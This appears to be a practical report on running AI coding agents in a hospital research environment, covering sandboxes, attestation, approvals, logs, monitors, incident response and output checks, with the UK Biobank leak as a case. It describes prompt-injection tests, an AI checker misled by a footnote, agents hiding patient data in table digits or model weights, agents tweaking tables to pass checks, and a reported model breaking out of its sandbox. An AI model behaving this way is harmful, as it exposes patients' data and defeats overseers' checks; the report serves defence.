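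Those settings still let the agent read almost any file that the user can read. That may be reasonable on a supercomputer, where the main worry is that an agent will delete or overwrite something, but in a TRE, reading the wrong file is itself a breach. CSCS's other main example suits patient data better because it runs the agent in a container, a packaged environment where the agent sees only listed folders. The project folder is read-only, and only the output folder keeps the agent's results after the container closes. The container does not restrict network access, so a TRE would still need its firewall.

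HMCTS requires its developers to run coding agents in containers, to isolate the agents from other workspaces. Developers must remove all special system privileges and restore only those they need. They must also filter the requests that programs can make to the operating system, and must not give the container access to home folders or login keys. A TRE could adopt most of these rules as they stand, but not the network rule, because HMCTS only recommends blocking non-essential websites.

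The settings in the agent program are still worth using because they can stop a simple mistake early and return the reason for the refusal. The agent may then find a permitted way to do the job. CSCS advises starting with strict settings and relaxing them as users learn how a particular agent and model behave.

A sandbox can also have flaws. Anthropic reported that an outside testing partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit one to read files outside its environment, and rated the incident as low severity. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newer model shows less of this behaviour. An operator should still keep other people's credentials off the agent's machine, so that a flaw in the sandbox cannot expose them.

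### Proving which agent is running

An agent's account and credential identify it by name, but they don't show whether someone has changed the model behind it. Attestation can detect such a change by comparing what is running with a version the operator has approved.

The comparison relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint. The operator records the fingerprints of the approved model, system prompt and tools. When a session starts, a trusted part of the machine recalculates them and signs the result. The operator's system issues the agent's four-hour credential only if the new fingerprints match the recorded ones.

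*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for running AI agents on a cloud provider's machines. It uses AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips that hide a program's memory from the machine's owner. The hardware certifies the first software to start, which measures the next layer, and so on up to the model, the agent's code and the user's request. A user can therefore check the whole stack without relying on the provider's assurances.

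In the team's prototype, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, or about 25 seconds in all. Each request then added about 0.2 seconds. The initial 25 seconds is a small delay in a four-hour session, and Omega can reuse some of the results.

The prototype lacked an important part of the design, the hardware privilege levels meant to separate agents from the software supervising them. The team also tested it without the trusted start-up sequence. A computer-checked proof shows that a valid report must come from a genuine Omega system, but it covers only the exchange of messages and assumes that the hardware works correctly. The timings are therefore better evidence that attestation is fast enough to be practical than that Omega would withstand an attack.

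Omega also checks each tool call against written rules. The team planted malicious instructions of five kinds, such as one telling the agent to email a private file. Between 90% and 100% of the attacks succeeded without the rules, depending on the kind, and none succeeded with them, although blocking one kind depended on the user refusing a request for confirmation. The researchers wrote a rule for each attack they tested, so an unfamiliar attack might still succeed. The agent, running on GPT-OSS-120B, made the correct tool call for 99% of ordinary requests, but for only 81% when the attack was present and the rules were on.

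Nguyen and Husain measured attestation separately from their other checks. The table shows the share of attacks that failed before and after they added attestation.

| Attack | Without attestation | With attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Editing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hiding instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

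The swapped-in model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the work it received, so no other part of the system detected the swap. The gain for replaced tools is less certain than it looks, because results also moved by 10 to 25 points between rounds for attacks that no check addressed.

These tests ran in a single program that measured itself. The software Nguyen and Husain released relies on reports from the machine hosting the agent, and an intruder who controls that machine could falsify them. This is a serious weakness when two organisations don't trust each other's machines. It matters less to a hospital that runs the model on its own server, where an ordinary script could check the model file's fingerprint at the start of each session. The special hardware is more useful when the model runs on a borrowed supercomputer or in the cloud.

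The operator also has to decide what to fingerprint. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A fingerprint of the underlying model alone would probably not distinguish Fable from Mythos. An approval that depends on safeguards, a filter or a particular harness should cover those parts too.

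### An approved agent can still misbehave

Attestation cannot show that an agent will behave well. The income error in Ministral's survey data and the 184 eyes missing from Claude's analysis both came from the models the researchers had chosen to test, so attestation would have passed those models. Omega's design relies on components behaving as expected once they pass the check, but the unchanged 52% for hidden instructions shows that passing does not ensure this.

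Attestation makes earlier test results more useful. In Nguyen and Husain's trials without defences, two of the five models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted 93% of the time, so a hospital that has tested one model needs to know that nobody has since replaced it.

Li and colleagues extend the idea from software to behaviour by monitoring whether an agent stays within the limits set for its task. The operator signs those limits and ties them to the agent's job so that nobody can substitute looser ones. The monitoring software checks them once a second. In tests on a real machine, it caught four kinds of attack in about half a second each, and in a separate simulation it raised no false alarms over 42 ordinary actions.

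The monitoring reacts only after something has happened. Before it caught the attacks, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. If each stroke record takes 200 characters, 519 bytes can hold the records of two patients and part of a third. A file permission that stops the agent from opening the table would have protected all the patients' records.

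## Approving, recording and stopping an agent's actions

Permissions limit what the stroke team's agent can reach, but the agent could still take a permitted action at the wrong time, such as starting a job that will occupy the hospital's computers all night. The operator also needs a way to refer some decisions to a person, a record of what the agent did, and a means of stopping it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the UK, the US, Canada and New Zealand, recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, that rules out any agent that opens patients' records, however simple its task. A hospital that uses one anyway is going beyond the agencies' advice, and the data controller should know this before agreeing. The hospital can still use the rest of the guidance,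 such as the suggestion to increase an agent's independence in stages. The stroke team could begin with invented records.

### Sorting actions by consequence

The six agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Most of an agent's actions in the stroke study would fall into five kinds.

| Action | Worst likely result | Can someone undo it? | Who approves it |
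|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the study's approved tables | Records appear in prompts and logs | No | Nobody each time |
| Writing in its own folder | A lost or faulty file | Yes, from a saved copy | Nobody |
| Submitting a large job | Hours of wasted computing | Partly, by cancelling it | A researcher on the study |
| Writing to a shared service | Another project reads or runs the file | Rarely | The TRE's operator |
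| Requesting release | Patient details leave the TRE | No | A researcher, then an output checker |

The agent can read these tables unattended because the data controller has already approved them for the study, and the database blocks requests for any others. Asking Amara to confirm each query would only repeat that approval.

Amara should read the script for a large job before it runs. Suppose the team later wants to refit its model 1,000 times on random samples of patients, to see how stable the estimates are. The job would occupy shared machines for hours, and any mistake in the script would affect all 1,000 results. Short test jobs, perhaps up to ten minutes on one processor, could run without her review.

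Amara's approval should cover only the version she read. DRCF (2026), a forum of UK regulators, reports that firms favour permission that expires when a task is complete, because the limits of an agent's authority can become unclear as it keeps working. For a job, the operator could store the script's fingerprint when Amara approves it and set the scheduler to refuse the script if it has changed since.

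The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has misunderstood its task could easily misjudge the risk as well.

### Approval in Pegasus AI Studio

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a working system with rules of this kind. Researchers use the Studio website to build and run large computations on shared machines, with help from coding agents. It has three levels of autonomy:

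- **Assist:** the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies.
- **Approve:** the agent makes changes and runs commands, but needs confirmation for riskier writes and for every workflow submission.
- **Autopilot:** the agent acts without confirmation.

The default is "approve". The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder. Otherwise it could change its own permission settings. Submitting a workflow always needs approval, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

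In one case, an agent was rebuilding the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The first two runs failed because three of the four software packages they needed were missing. The agent read the logs and explained the fault. With the user's approval, it then rebuilt the packages, fixed three more problems and submitted the workflow again. All 55 jobs finished in under nine minutes, less than an hour after the first failure. The user approved the workflow as a whole and did not have to confirm each job separately.

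Studio keeps a record of each failed run, which Thareja and colleagues call a failure episode. The record includes whether the user asked the assistant for help, whether they reran the workflow and how that run ended. Studio then asks the user whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem. The developers plan to use the answers to decide which actions could safely run without approval, but they had not collected any when they published. Most users so far have been the developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

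Counting failure episodes would miss the errors that matter most in the stroke study. Ministral's faulty income variable came from a script that ran without a warning, so the error would not have started an episode. A TRE would also need to count the corrections researchers make after successful runs.

Showing that an agent's error rate is low would also take many cases. If an agent resubmits *n* repaired jobs and none needs correction, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is roughly 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 300 resubmissions is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 resubmissions with no errors.

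### Four hundred approvals a day

People often propose a "human in the loop" as the answer to the risks of agents. Suppose each of the hospital's 200 daily sessions needs approval twice, and one member of staff answers every request. At 20 seconds each, the 400 requests would take that person 2 hours and 13 minutes a day.

An approver can read a file name and click "yes" in twenty seconds, but reading even a short script might take two minutes. At that rate, the 400 daily requests would take more than 13 hours. The approver also gets used to agreeing. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful one will arrive about every two and a half days, among 999 that deserve approval.

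If the 40 projects shared the work, each team would have ten requests a day. Researchers can judge better than central staff whether a job makes sense for their study. However, they want the job to run, and they may not know who else uses a shared service. It therefore makes sense for researchers to approve jobs and for the operator to approve writes to shared services.

Even a careful approver sees only what the request shows. A request to "Run clean_data.R" does not show that the script also saves a table in another folder. A written explanation from the agent may not help, since the physicians in Hauke and colleagues' test rarely noticed what a summary had left out.

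*Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that AISI considered human review and good security practice critical to limiting the damage in its own incident. It also cites human vigilance as more important than technical barriers when agents are more capable. That ranking is hard to apply to data cleaning, where an agent takes thousands of small steps. DRCF describes agents as working at "machine pace while assurance runs at human speed".

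Approval is most useful when it is limited to a few consequential actions a day and permissions block anything that nobody should approve. The agencies recommend testing whether an agent can bypass its human approvers. An operator could also test the approvers by occasionally inserting an invented harmful request and checking whether anyone refuses it.

### What a useful record contains

After a mistake, the hospital will need to know what the agent did and who allowed it. Rerunning the same prompt may not show this, because an agent can act differently each time, so the operator has to record actions as they happen.

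| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and system prompt | Which agent was running? |
| The researcher's request and the text the agent read | What was it responding to? |
| Tool calls, with exact commands and results | What did it do? |
| Files and tables read and written | Whose data and which results did it affect? |
| The agent's account, the project and the person who started the session | Who was responsible? |
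| Approvals and refusals, with the version the approver saw | What did someone allow? |

Studio's agents use the researcher's own account, so the scheduler records an agent's job as the researcher's. A TRE that copies Studio's approval rules should still give the agent a separate account.

An agent's summary of its own work is not a sufficient record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing what agents report with system logs. If the stroke agent reports reading three tables but the database logs show it read four, someone should find out why.

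The agent must not be able to alter those logs. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that is asked to "clean up the firewall logs" while installing software updates, and deletes them because its permissions allow it. They advise denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### Who may read the record, and for how long

A full record of the stroke agent's work is sensitive because it contains the patient data the agent read and any keys that appeared in its commands. A store of such records from 40 projects would be an attractive target for attackers.

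Studio always records usage figures, such as the number of tokens and the length of each tool call. It keeps the text of prompts and commands only if the user opts in. That protects researchers' privacy, but a TRE mainly has to protect patients, and it can't investigate a session if the user didn't opt in. A hospital could instead make recording a condition of using an agent and split the record into two parts.

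An activity log would hold times, accounts, table names, row counts and approvals, and security staff could search it every day. A content log would hold prompts, commands and results, and stay within the stroke study's boundary. The stroke team could read it, since they can already see the data, but security staff could open it only for a specific investigation. Commands belong in the content log because a database query can include a patient's number.

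The agencies' guidance sets no retention period. UK Biobank's experience is a reason to keep activity logs for a long time, since staff investigating the April 2026 listings had to search logs from almost two years earlier. For example, the hospital might keep the activity log for two years after the project ends, and the content log for 90 days after each session, or longer if investigators need it. The data controller should agree to the actual periods before the first session, because deleting the content log early limits what anyone can later discover about a mistake.

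### A hundred alerts to find five harmful actions

If each of the hospital's 200 daily sessions involves 50 actions, the logs gain 10,000 entries a day. Nobody can read them all, so a monitoring program has to select which ones a person sees.

Suppose five of the 10,000 actions are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- True alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
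- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Staff therefore receive about 104 alerts a day, of which only four or five are real. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 17.4 hours, which is more than two people can work in a normal day. Covering nights and weekends would take more staff. The monitor would also miss an average of one harmful action every two days.

A better detection rate would hardly change the workload, whereas fewer false alarms would change it a great deal:

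| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alerts per day | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 104 | 17.4 hours |
| 99% | 1% | 105 | 17.5 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 14 | 2.4 hours |

Five harmful actions a day is probably too high an estimate for data cleaning. If the true number were one every seven days, the monitor would raise nearly 800 false alerts for each real one, and staff would soon stop expecting to find anything.

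Pausing the agent automatically after every alert would save staff from responding at once, but it would interrupt too much work. If 1% of harmless actions trigger a false alarm, a harmless session of 50 actions has about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The hospital should therefore reserve automatic pauses for events that almost never happen in legitimate work, such as an attempt to open another project's database or change a log. A narrow set of permissions makes these events easy to define. Less specific signs, such as an unusually long script, can wait for a daily review. A small TRE that can't staff a daily review should run fewer sessions or give its agents less access.

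### Time and computing limits

Rate limits work without anyone having to judge what an agent intended. The agencies recommend using them to interrupt long-running tasks, and describe a hypothetical group of agents that keep revising their plans and handing work to each other until the system runs short of resources.

For an afternoon of data cleaning, the operator might limit the agent to four hours, a fixed number of calls to the model and five refused actions. After the fifth refusal, the agent stops and Amara looks at what it was trying to do. She might find that it needed a table the team forgot to request.

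Fixed limits can miss a job that is stuck but still within its allowance. In a test of Studio, a step that normally took seconds occupied a machine for 40 minutes while the page showed no failure. Studio now flags a step that has run for at least ten minutes and at least five times as long as usual.

These controls mostly prevent waste. They would not prevent a quick breach, since copying a table of 8,000 patients to the wrong folder could take less than a second.

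### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on agents in August 2026, pending formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. SC Magazine UK reports that the centre considers the ability to halt an agent immediately essential. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, because jobs it has already submitted can keep running on other machines.

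Suppose a monitor shows that the stroke agent has opened a file belonging to the diabetes team. The person on duty could respond in this order:

1. Freeze the agent's virtual machine and cut its network connections. Switching the machine off would erase its memory, which may show what the agent was doing.
2. Withdraw the agent's credentials and close its open connections. Some services check a key only when a connection begins.
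3. Suspend its jobs, along with those of any other agents it started. Cancelling them could destroy evidence if the scheduler erases each job's temporary folder when the job ends.
4. Copy the disk, memory, temporary folders, logs and code to storage that neither the agent nor the project team can change, and record the copies' fingerprints.
5. Use the logs to establish which records the agent read and where it wrote anything.

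The agent is frozen before its credentials are revoked because an agent whose requests are suddenly refused may look for another way to finish its task. Staff should also confirm that the old credentials no longer work.

Anyone on duty should be able to stop a single agent without asking permission, since a mistaken stop loses a team an afternoon's work at most. Shutting down the model server or package mirror, however, would interrupt all 40 projects. The hospital should decide in advance who may take a shared service offline, and on what evidence. In the slides *Incident response preparation AI systems*, Saul (2026), who heads Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises writing a decision tree before an incident to set out what staff can isolate without halting essential work.

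### Telling people and starting again

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because someone instructed the agent to take them.

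That distinction helps in studying how agents behave, but it should not delay a hospital's response. The diabetes patients' privacy suffers just as much whether or not a planted sentence in a discharge letter caused the agent to open their file. Staff may not know the cause for days, so the same emergency procedure should cover both cases.

The US agencies also define near-misses, which are events that create a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one. For example, an agent might find the diabetes folder unlocked but open nothing. The operator should record the near-miss and lock the folder, because the next agent may read the files.

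After an incident, the operator should promptly tell the data controllers for both studies, the two research teams and the person responsible for data protection at the hospital. The data controllers can then decide whether they must inform a regulator or the patients. The first message should include which records the agent opened and when, whether anyone else could see them, and what staff still don't know. The operator should not wait for a full explanation of the agent's behaviour before sending it.

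People also need a way to report incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for outsiders, and UK Biobank learned of the 2026 listings from an anonymous researcher. In the hospital, a diabetes researcher who finds an unfamiliar file should know whom to call.

The US agencies advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. For the stroke team, that means correcting the folder's permissions, checking the other 39 projects for the same mistake and issuing new credentials. The agencies also recommend drills. The hospital could run one on invented records by starting an agent, queuing a long job and asking the person on duty to stop everything. If the job is still running ten minutes later, the procedure needs to be improved.

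## Checking what leaves the environment

Permissions, approvals and monitoring apply to an agent while it works inside the TRE. But the stroke team eventually has to publish results, and nobody can recall a table once it is in a journal. Output checkers therefore examine files at the airlock using statistical disclosure control, methods for preventing published results from revealing facts about individuals.

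### Small counts and hidden totals

Most operators set a minimum for the patient counts they release. For example, the hospital might refuse to release any count from 1 to 9. Without that rule, a table might show that the only stroke patient aged over 100 on a ward was readmitted, and a neighbour could work out who that was. A count of two would be little better, because either patient could subtract themselves and learn about the other.

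Blanking out a small number does not hide it if a reader can calculate it from the rest of the table:

| Ward | Patients readmitted |
|---|---|
| Ward A | 23 |
| Ward B | Hidden |
| Both wards | 27 |

If a table hides Ward B's count of 4 but includes it in the total, a reader can recover it by subtracting the other wards' counts. To prevent this, UK Biobank tells its researchers to leave hidden counts out of the totals, or to round every number to a multiple of at least five and add up the rounded figures. Websites that let visitors browse summary statistics need at least 100 participants in each cell.

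A large count can also reveal something about an individual. If all 14 patients who received a particular drug were readmitted to hospital, anyone who knows that a patient received it also knows that the patient was readmitted. Checkers therefore look for groups in which everyone, or nobody, had the outcome.

### One clinic behind most of a total

Tables of money need a different check, because one contributor may account for most of a total. Suppose the stroke team reports that the hospital paid £500,000 to 12 rehabilitation clinics. Twelve passes the minimum count. But the largest clinic received £400,000 and the second largest £70,000, which leaves £30,000 for the other ten. The second-largest clinic knows its own income and can subtract it:

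£500,000 − £70,000 = £430,000.

That estimate of its competitor's income is only 7.5% too high. A dominance rule blocks totals like this. One version blocks a total if the two largest contributors make up more than 90% of it (here they make up 94%). Another blocks it if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contribution to within 10%. Averages need the same check, since anyone who knows the number of clinics can multiply the average by it to get the total.

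Regression results are usually safer because each coefficient depends on data from many patients. The exceptions are models with almost as many variables as patients, and variables that single out one patient.

### Two safe tables that reveal one patient

Suppose the team publishes readmissions for one ward, then publishes them again for patients under 90. The ward had only one older patient.

| Table | Patients | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
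|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ward | 41 | 12 | 29 |
| Patients under 90 | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Although every published number meets a minimum count of 10, anyone who knows the older patient can subtract one table from the other and learn that the patient was readmitted. Statisticians call this differencing. If the second table had shown 12 readmissions, the same person would have learned that the patient was not readmitted.

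Rounding to the nearest five would have helped here, because both tables would then show 10 of 40. It would not have helped if the counts had been 13 and 12, since 13 rounds to 15 and 12 to 10. A reader who knew the tables differed by one patient could still tell that this patient was readmitted. Removing one readmitted patient changes the rounded figure for one in every five starting counts.

It is safer to use the same patients in both tables or to withhold the second. To do either, the checker has to know the first table exists. A colleague may have released it months earlier, perhaps for another project using the same records.

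Comparing tables two at a time does not catch everything:

| Table | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ward | 81 | 32 |
| Men | 41 | 16 |
| Women under 90 | 39 | 15 |

Subtracting the second and third tables from the first leaves one woman aged 90 or over, who was readmitted. Any two of these tables differ by at least 40 patients, so a checker comparing pairs would find nothing wrong.

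### Five hundred outputs from one agent

A human team might submit 20 outputs at the end of a study. The number of pairs to compare is

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190.

An agent that produced 500 outputs would create

500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 pairs.

Checking 500 outputs individually, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 83 hours, or more than two working weeks. Comparing every pair would take another 347 hours, even at ten seconds a pair, and there are more than 20 million possible sets of three.

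Agents are also likely to produce tables that differ by only a few patients. Suppose the stroke agent makes the same kind of cut-off mistake that Claude made with the eye data and leaves out patients aged exactly 70. If it then corrects the script and runs it again, the two tables will differ only by those patients. Researchers make such corrections too, but they usually throw away the first version. An agent told to export the results may submit both.

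The hospital could limit each request to 20 outputs, which would take a checker 3 hours and 20 minutes to review. Researchers would then have to choose which results the paper needs. But a researcher could still get 500 outputs by making 25 requests, so the project needs an overall limit too. Both limits should count tables or cells instead of files, since one spreadsheet can hold hundreds of tables.

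A program can easily compare all 124,750 pairs of tables if it knows which patients are behind each table. The operator could keep that list inside the TRE for every released output and flag any new table whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten patients. This check would flag the tables of 41 and 40 patients, but not the set of three. To reduce the risk from such sets, the team can fix its age bands and other subgroups before the agent starts, so that there are fewer overlapping groups to combine.

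### Files that contain more than the results

The visible part of a file may be harmless while the rest contains patient data. In R, a saved regression model normally includes the data used to fit it, so a file that appears to hold only ten coefficients may also hold the values of the model's variables for 8,000 patients. Spreadsheets can have hidden sheets, and a pivot table can keep a copy of the records it summarises. A notebook, which combines code with its results, saves any rows the agent printed.

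Figures have similar problems. Each dot on a scatter plot usually represents one patient, and some image formats store its exact position. The outliers on a box plot also represent individuals. The airlock could accept only plain-text tables and flat images made of pixels, which a person can inspect in full. Researchers could no longer edit figures outside the TRE, but they could redraw most of them from an approved table.

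Code needs checking because it may identify patients. An agent fixing a fault might write a line that excludes patient 40172 and add a comment that the patient died on 3 March. UK Biobank says that careless exposure of its data most often happens when researchers post analysis code in public repositories and participants' data goes with it. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* recounts that, a month before the April incident, the Guardian reported that approved researchers had repeatedly exposed data by accident in this way.

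The agent's logs and reports should stay inside by default. If the stroke team wants others to be able to reproduce its work, it can release the instructions and the final code after checking both, and leave out the transcript.

Someone could also hide data in an ordinary table. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent add ten extra decimal places to each of 500 cells. Those 5,000 digits are more than enough to encode whether each of the 8,000 patients was readmitted. A checker would see only an untidy table. Rounding the table with a program that the agent cannot change would remove most of the room for hidden data. For important results, the operator could also rerun the approved code and confirm that it produces the same numbers.

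### How participant data left UK Biobank

The UK Biobank incident shows what can happen when a platform restricts access without checking outputs, although no AI agent was involved. The platform marked UK Biobank's own data files as non-downloadable but let researchers download files they had created, because journals require researchers to publish results. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone modified participant-level data and then exported it.

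In April 2025, a year before the listings appeared, the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) quoted a letter in which some users warned UK Biobank that a malicious user "could trivially export data" from the platform in several ways.

The anonymous warning arrived on 14 April 2026. Staff searched Xianyu and found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public. UK Biobank's data analysts traced the three serious listings to approved research projects:

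| Listing | Where the trail led | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Records on all 500,000 participants | A project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not on the project used a colleague's account |
| Code for extracting protein measures, with a screenshot of data | The screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset matched a different project | Unexplained |
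| A dataset with some health outcomes | A project at Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not on the project used a registered researcher's account |

UK Biobank could not independently verify the explanations that the lead researchers at the two hospitals gave for the borrowed accounts. The Oversight Committee, which later reviewed the incident, does not know what motivated the sellers.

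UK Biobank's monitoring found none of the listings. The company that runs the platform could send alerts about unusual downloads only after they had happened. An independent expert appointed by the committee concluded that without the anonymous message, UK Biobank might never have known about the sales.

The records had no names or addresses. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in 14 years in which someone identified a participant without that person's help. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute disputes this reassurance. He points out that the Guardian showed two facts about a person could be enough to find them in leaked data. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since someone who identifies a participant has little reason to tell UK Biobank. The Oversight Committee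 found a lack of hard evidence on the risk and recommended new research, including on what newer AI models make possible.

A stroke agent could repeat the central mistake without being dishonest. Agents constantly create new files, and one of these could be a cleaned table of 8,000 patients. If the airlock let through every file created within a project, an agent told to export the results folder could send out the whole table. Separate accounts for agents would show afterwards which agent sent it, but only a check on the file's contents would stop it from leaving.

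UK Biobank's first response, a limit on the size of exported files, would do little in this case. At 200 characters a patient, the stroke table is 1.6 megabytes, smaller than many figure files. Even a yes or no for each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants fits into about 63 kilobytes.

### Half a year without the platform

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April and stopped all running analyses. It emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them to expect access again in early May. By June, the Oversight Committee had called that date unrealistic and made an output check a condition of reopening.

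UK Biobank says that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. If each person worked 1,600 hours a year and spent ten minutes on a file, 80 people could check 768,000 files a year. If a program safely cleared 95% of those, four people could check the remaining 38,400. UK Biobank therefore planned to start with manual checks and automate them later. It was buying the automated system in two parts: an airlock to hold the files, due in October or November 2026, and an AI-based "decision engine" to assess them. The oversight report's summary gives early 2027 as the date for the automated system, but its detailed timetable gives April to June 2027.

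Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be able to run analyses but not download results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* added that no data would leave without going through the airlock, and that similar controls would stop uploads from untrusted sources. In mid-September, users were still asking for a date.

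On 22 October, Collins wrote that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported this on 13 November and said the platform would reopen in stages. The December meeting at the University of Manchester is due to cover what users can take off the new platform.

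The closure disrupted research. Louise Thomas, a professor of metabolic imaging at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that work had "ground to a halt", including for PhD students. She also argued that some imaging research needs months of model development that the platform cannot support, and asked for exceptions. Her objection is a good reason to improve the computing inside a TRE but a weaker reason to allow downloads, because UK Biobank is still trying to recover old copies, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted data from finished projects.

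A hospital that plans to admit agents can avoid a similar shutdown by building its output check first. It should also work out how many outputs its checkers can handle in a week, and admit only as many agents as that limit allows.

### SACRO and the human checker

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is free software that applies disclosure rules as a researcher works. A team led from the University of the West of England developed it with DARE UK funding. It works with Python, R and Stata, and its commands closely resemble the ones researchers already use to make tables and fit regressions.

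In the stroke study, it would work like this:

1. Amara or her agent asks for a table of readmissions by ward, using SACRO's version of the usual command.
2. SACRO makes the table and counts the patients behind each cell. For totals and averages, it also tests for dominance.
3. It marks the table as a pass or a fail, and identifies the cells that caused a failure. Outputs that it has no rule for go to a person for review.
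4. Amara can have SACRO hide the small cells, or request an exception and explain why the table is safe.
5. SACRO collects the chosen outputs in a folder, with a record of the checks.
6. A human checker opens the folder in a viewer, reads the record and approves or refuses each output.

The operator sets the limits, so a TRE with more sensitive data can be stricter. Because the researcher learns about a small cell immediately, fewer unsafe tables should reach the airlock.

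People and software are good at different parts of the job.

| Task | Human checker | SACRO |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a count of 7 among 2,000 cells | Slow, and easy to miss when tired | Immediate |
| Applying the same limit every time | Varies between checkers | Consistent |
| Noticing that a rare job title identifies someone | Possible with local knowledge | Outside its rules |
| Allowing a harmless zero, such as men on a maternity ward | Easy | Needs an exception |
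| Comparing a table with last month's release | Impractical for hundreds of tables | Needs a separate program |

If SACRO passed 400 of the agent's 500 outputs, and a person spent one minute on each of those and ten minutes on each of the other 100, the review would take about 23 hours instead of 83. The saving depends on how many outputs are simple tables, and would be much smaller for a project that mostly produces figures.

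Immediate feedback could lead an agent to adjust a table until it passes. Suppose a table fails because one cell has nine patients. The agent might move the age limit by a year, which brings the cell up to ten. The new table passes, but it differs from an earlier one by a single patient, which creates a differencing problem. An agent could also bypass SACRO by making the table with ordinary commands.

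The operator should therefore run the checks again at the airlock, using a copy of SACRO that the agent cannot edit. Amara should write any request for an exception, because an agent can produce a convincing explanation for almost any table. The software should also show the checker how many versions of each table the agent tried.

UK Biobank's planned decision engine goes further than SACRO by using AI to judge whether a file is safe. The BMJ letter *Trust without safeguards* argues that researchers are not experts in disclosure risk, that well-run data services separate access to data from the release of results, and that someone independent has to review every output. UK Biobank argues that software would be more reliable and consistent at its scale, and would reduce the need for human review.

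A program can be independent of the researcher, so automation does not have to conflict with the letter's principle. But an AI checker that reads files, like any language model, can be misled by instructions in them. A table's footnote could include an instruction to approve the table, and an agent that had followed a planted instruction might write that footnote. Fixed rules such as SACRO's do not read footnotes. It would be sensible to let an AI checker refer files to a person, but not release files that the fixed rules have failed or cannot assess.

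The letter also criticises organisations for calling their platforms secure without showing that they are well governed. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* calls for independent oversight and accreditation. An accreditor could test an automated checker by submitting files with data on invented patients hidden in them and publishing how many got through.

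### Why a trained model can contain patients' data

The stroke team may want to release a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Some kinds of model contain actual patient records, not just a summary of the data. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction by finding the most similar past patients, so its file includes every past patient's record. A support vector machine keeps the records of the patients closest to the boundary between its two predictions.

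A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions. If one branch ends with a single patient aged 97 who arrived within 22 minutes and was readmitted, releasing the tree is equivalent to publishing a table cell with a count of one. Neural networks don't store rows of data, but they can memorise unusual examples during training. A language model trained on discharge letters might repeat a sentence from one of them. The UK Biobank committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data.

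Even a model that never reproduces a record can reveal who was in the study, because models tend to make more confident predictions about the cases they were trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone enters a person's details and uses the model's confidence to guess whether that person was in the training data. Everyone in this model's training data had a stroke, so correctly identifying someone as part of it also reveals that they had one.

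Agents make these risks harder to manage. An agent can train hundreds of models overnight and keep the one that fits best, which may be the one that has memorised the most. It could also deliberately hide data in a model. A network with a million four-byte parameters takes up 4 megabytes, more than twice the size of the whole stroke table, and nobody can check that many parameters by reading them. If the team needs to release such a model, the operator should review the training code, rerun it in a clean workspace and release the resulting model instead of the agent's.

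### Attacking a model before releasing it

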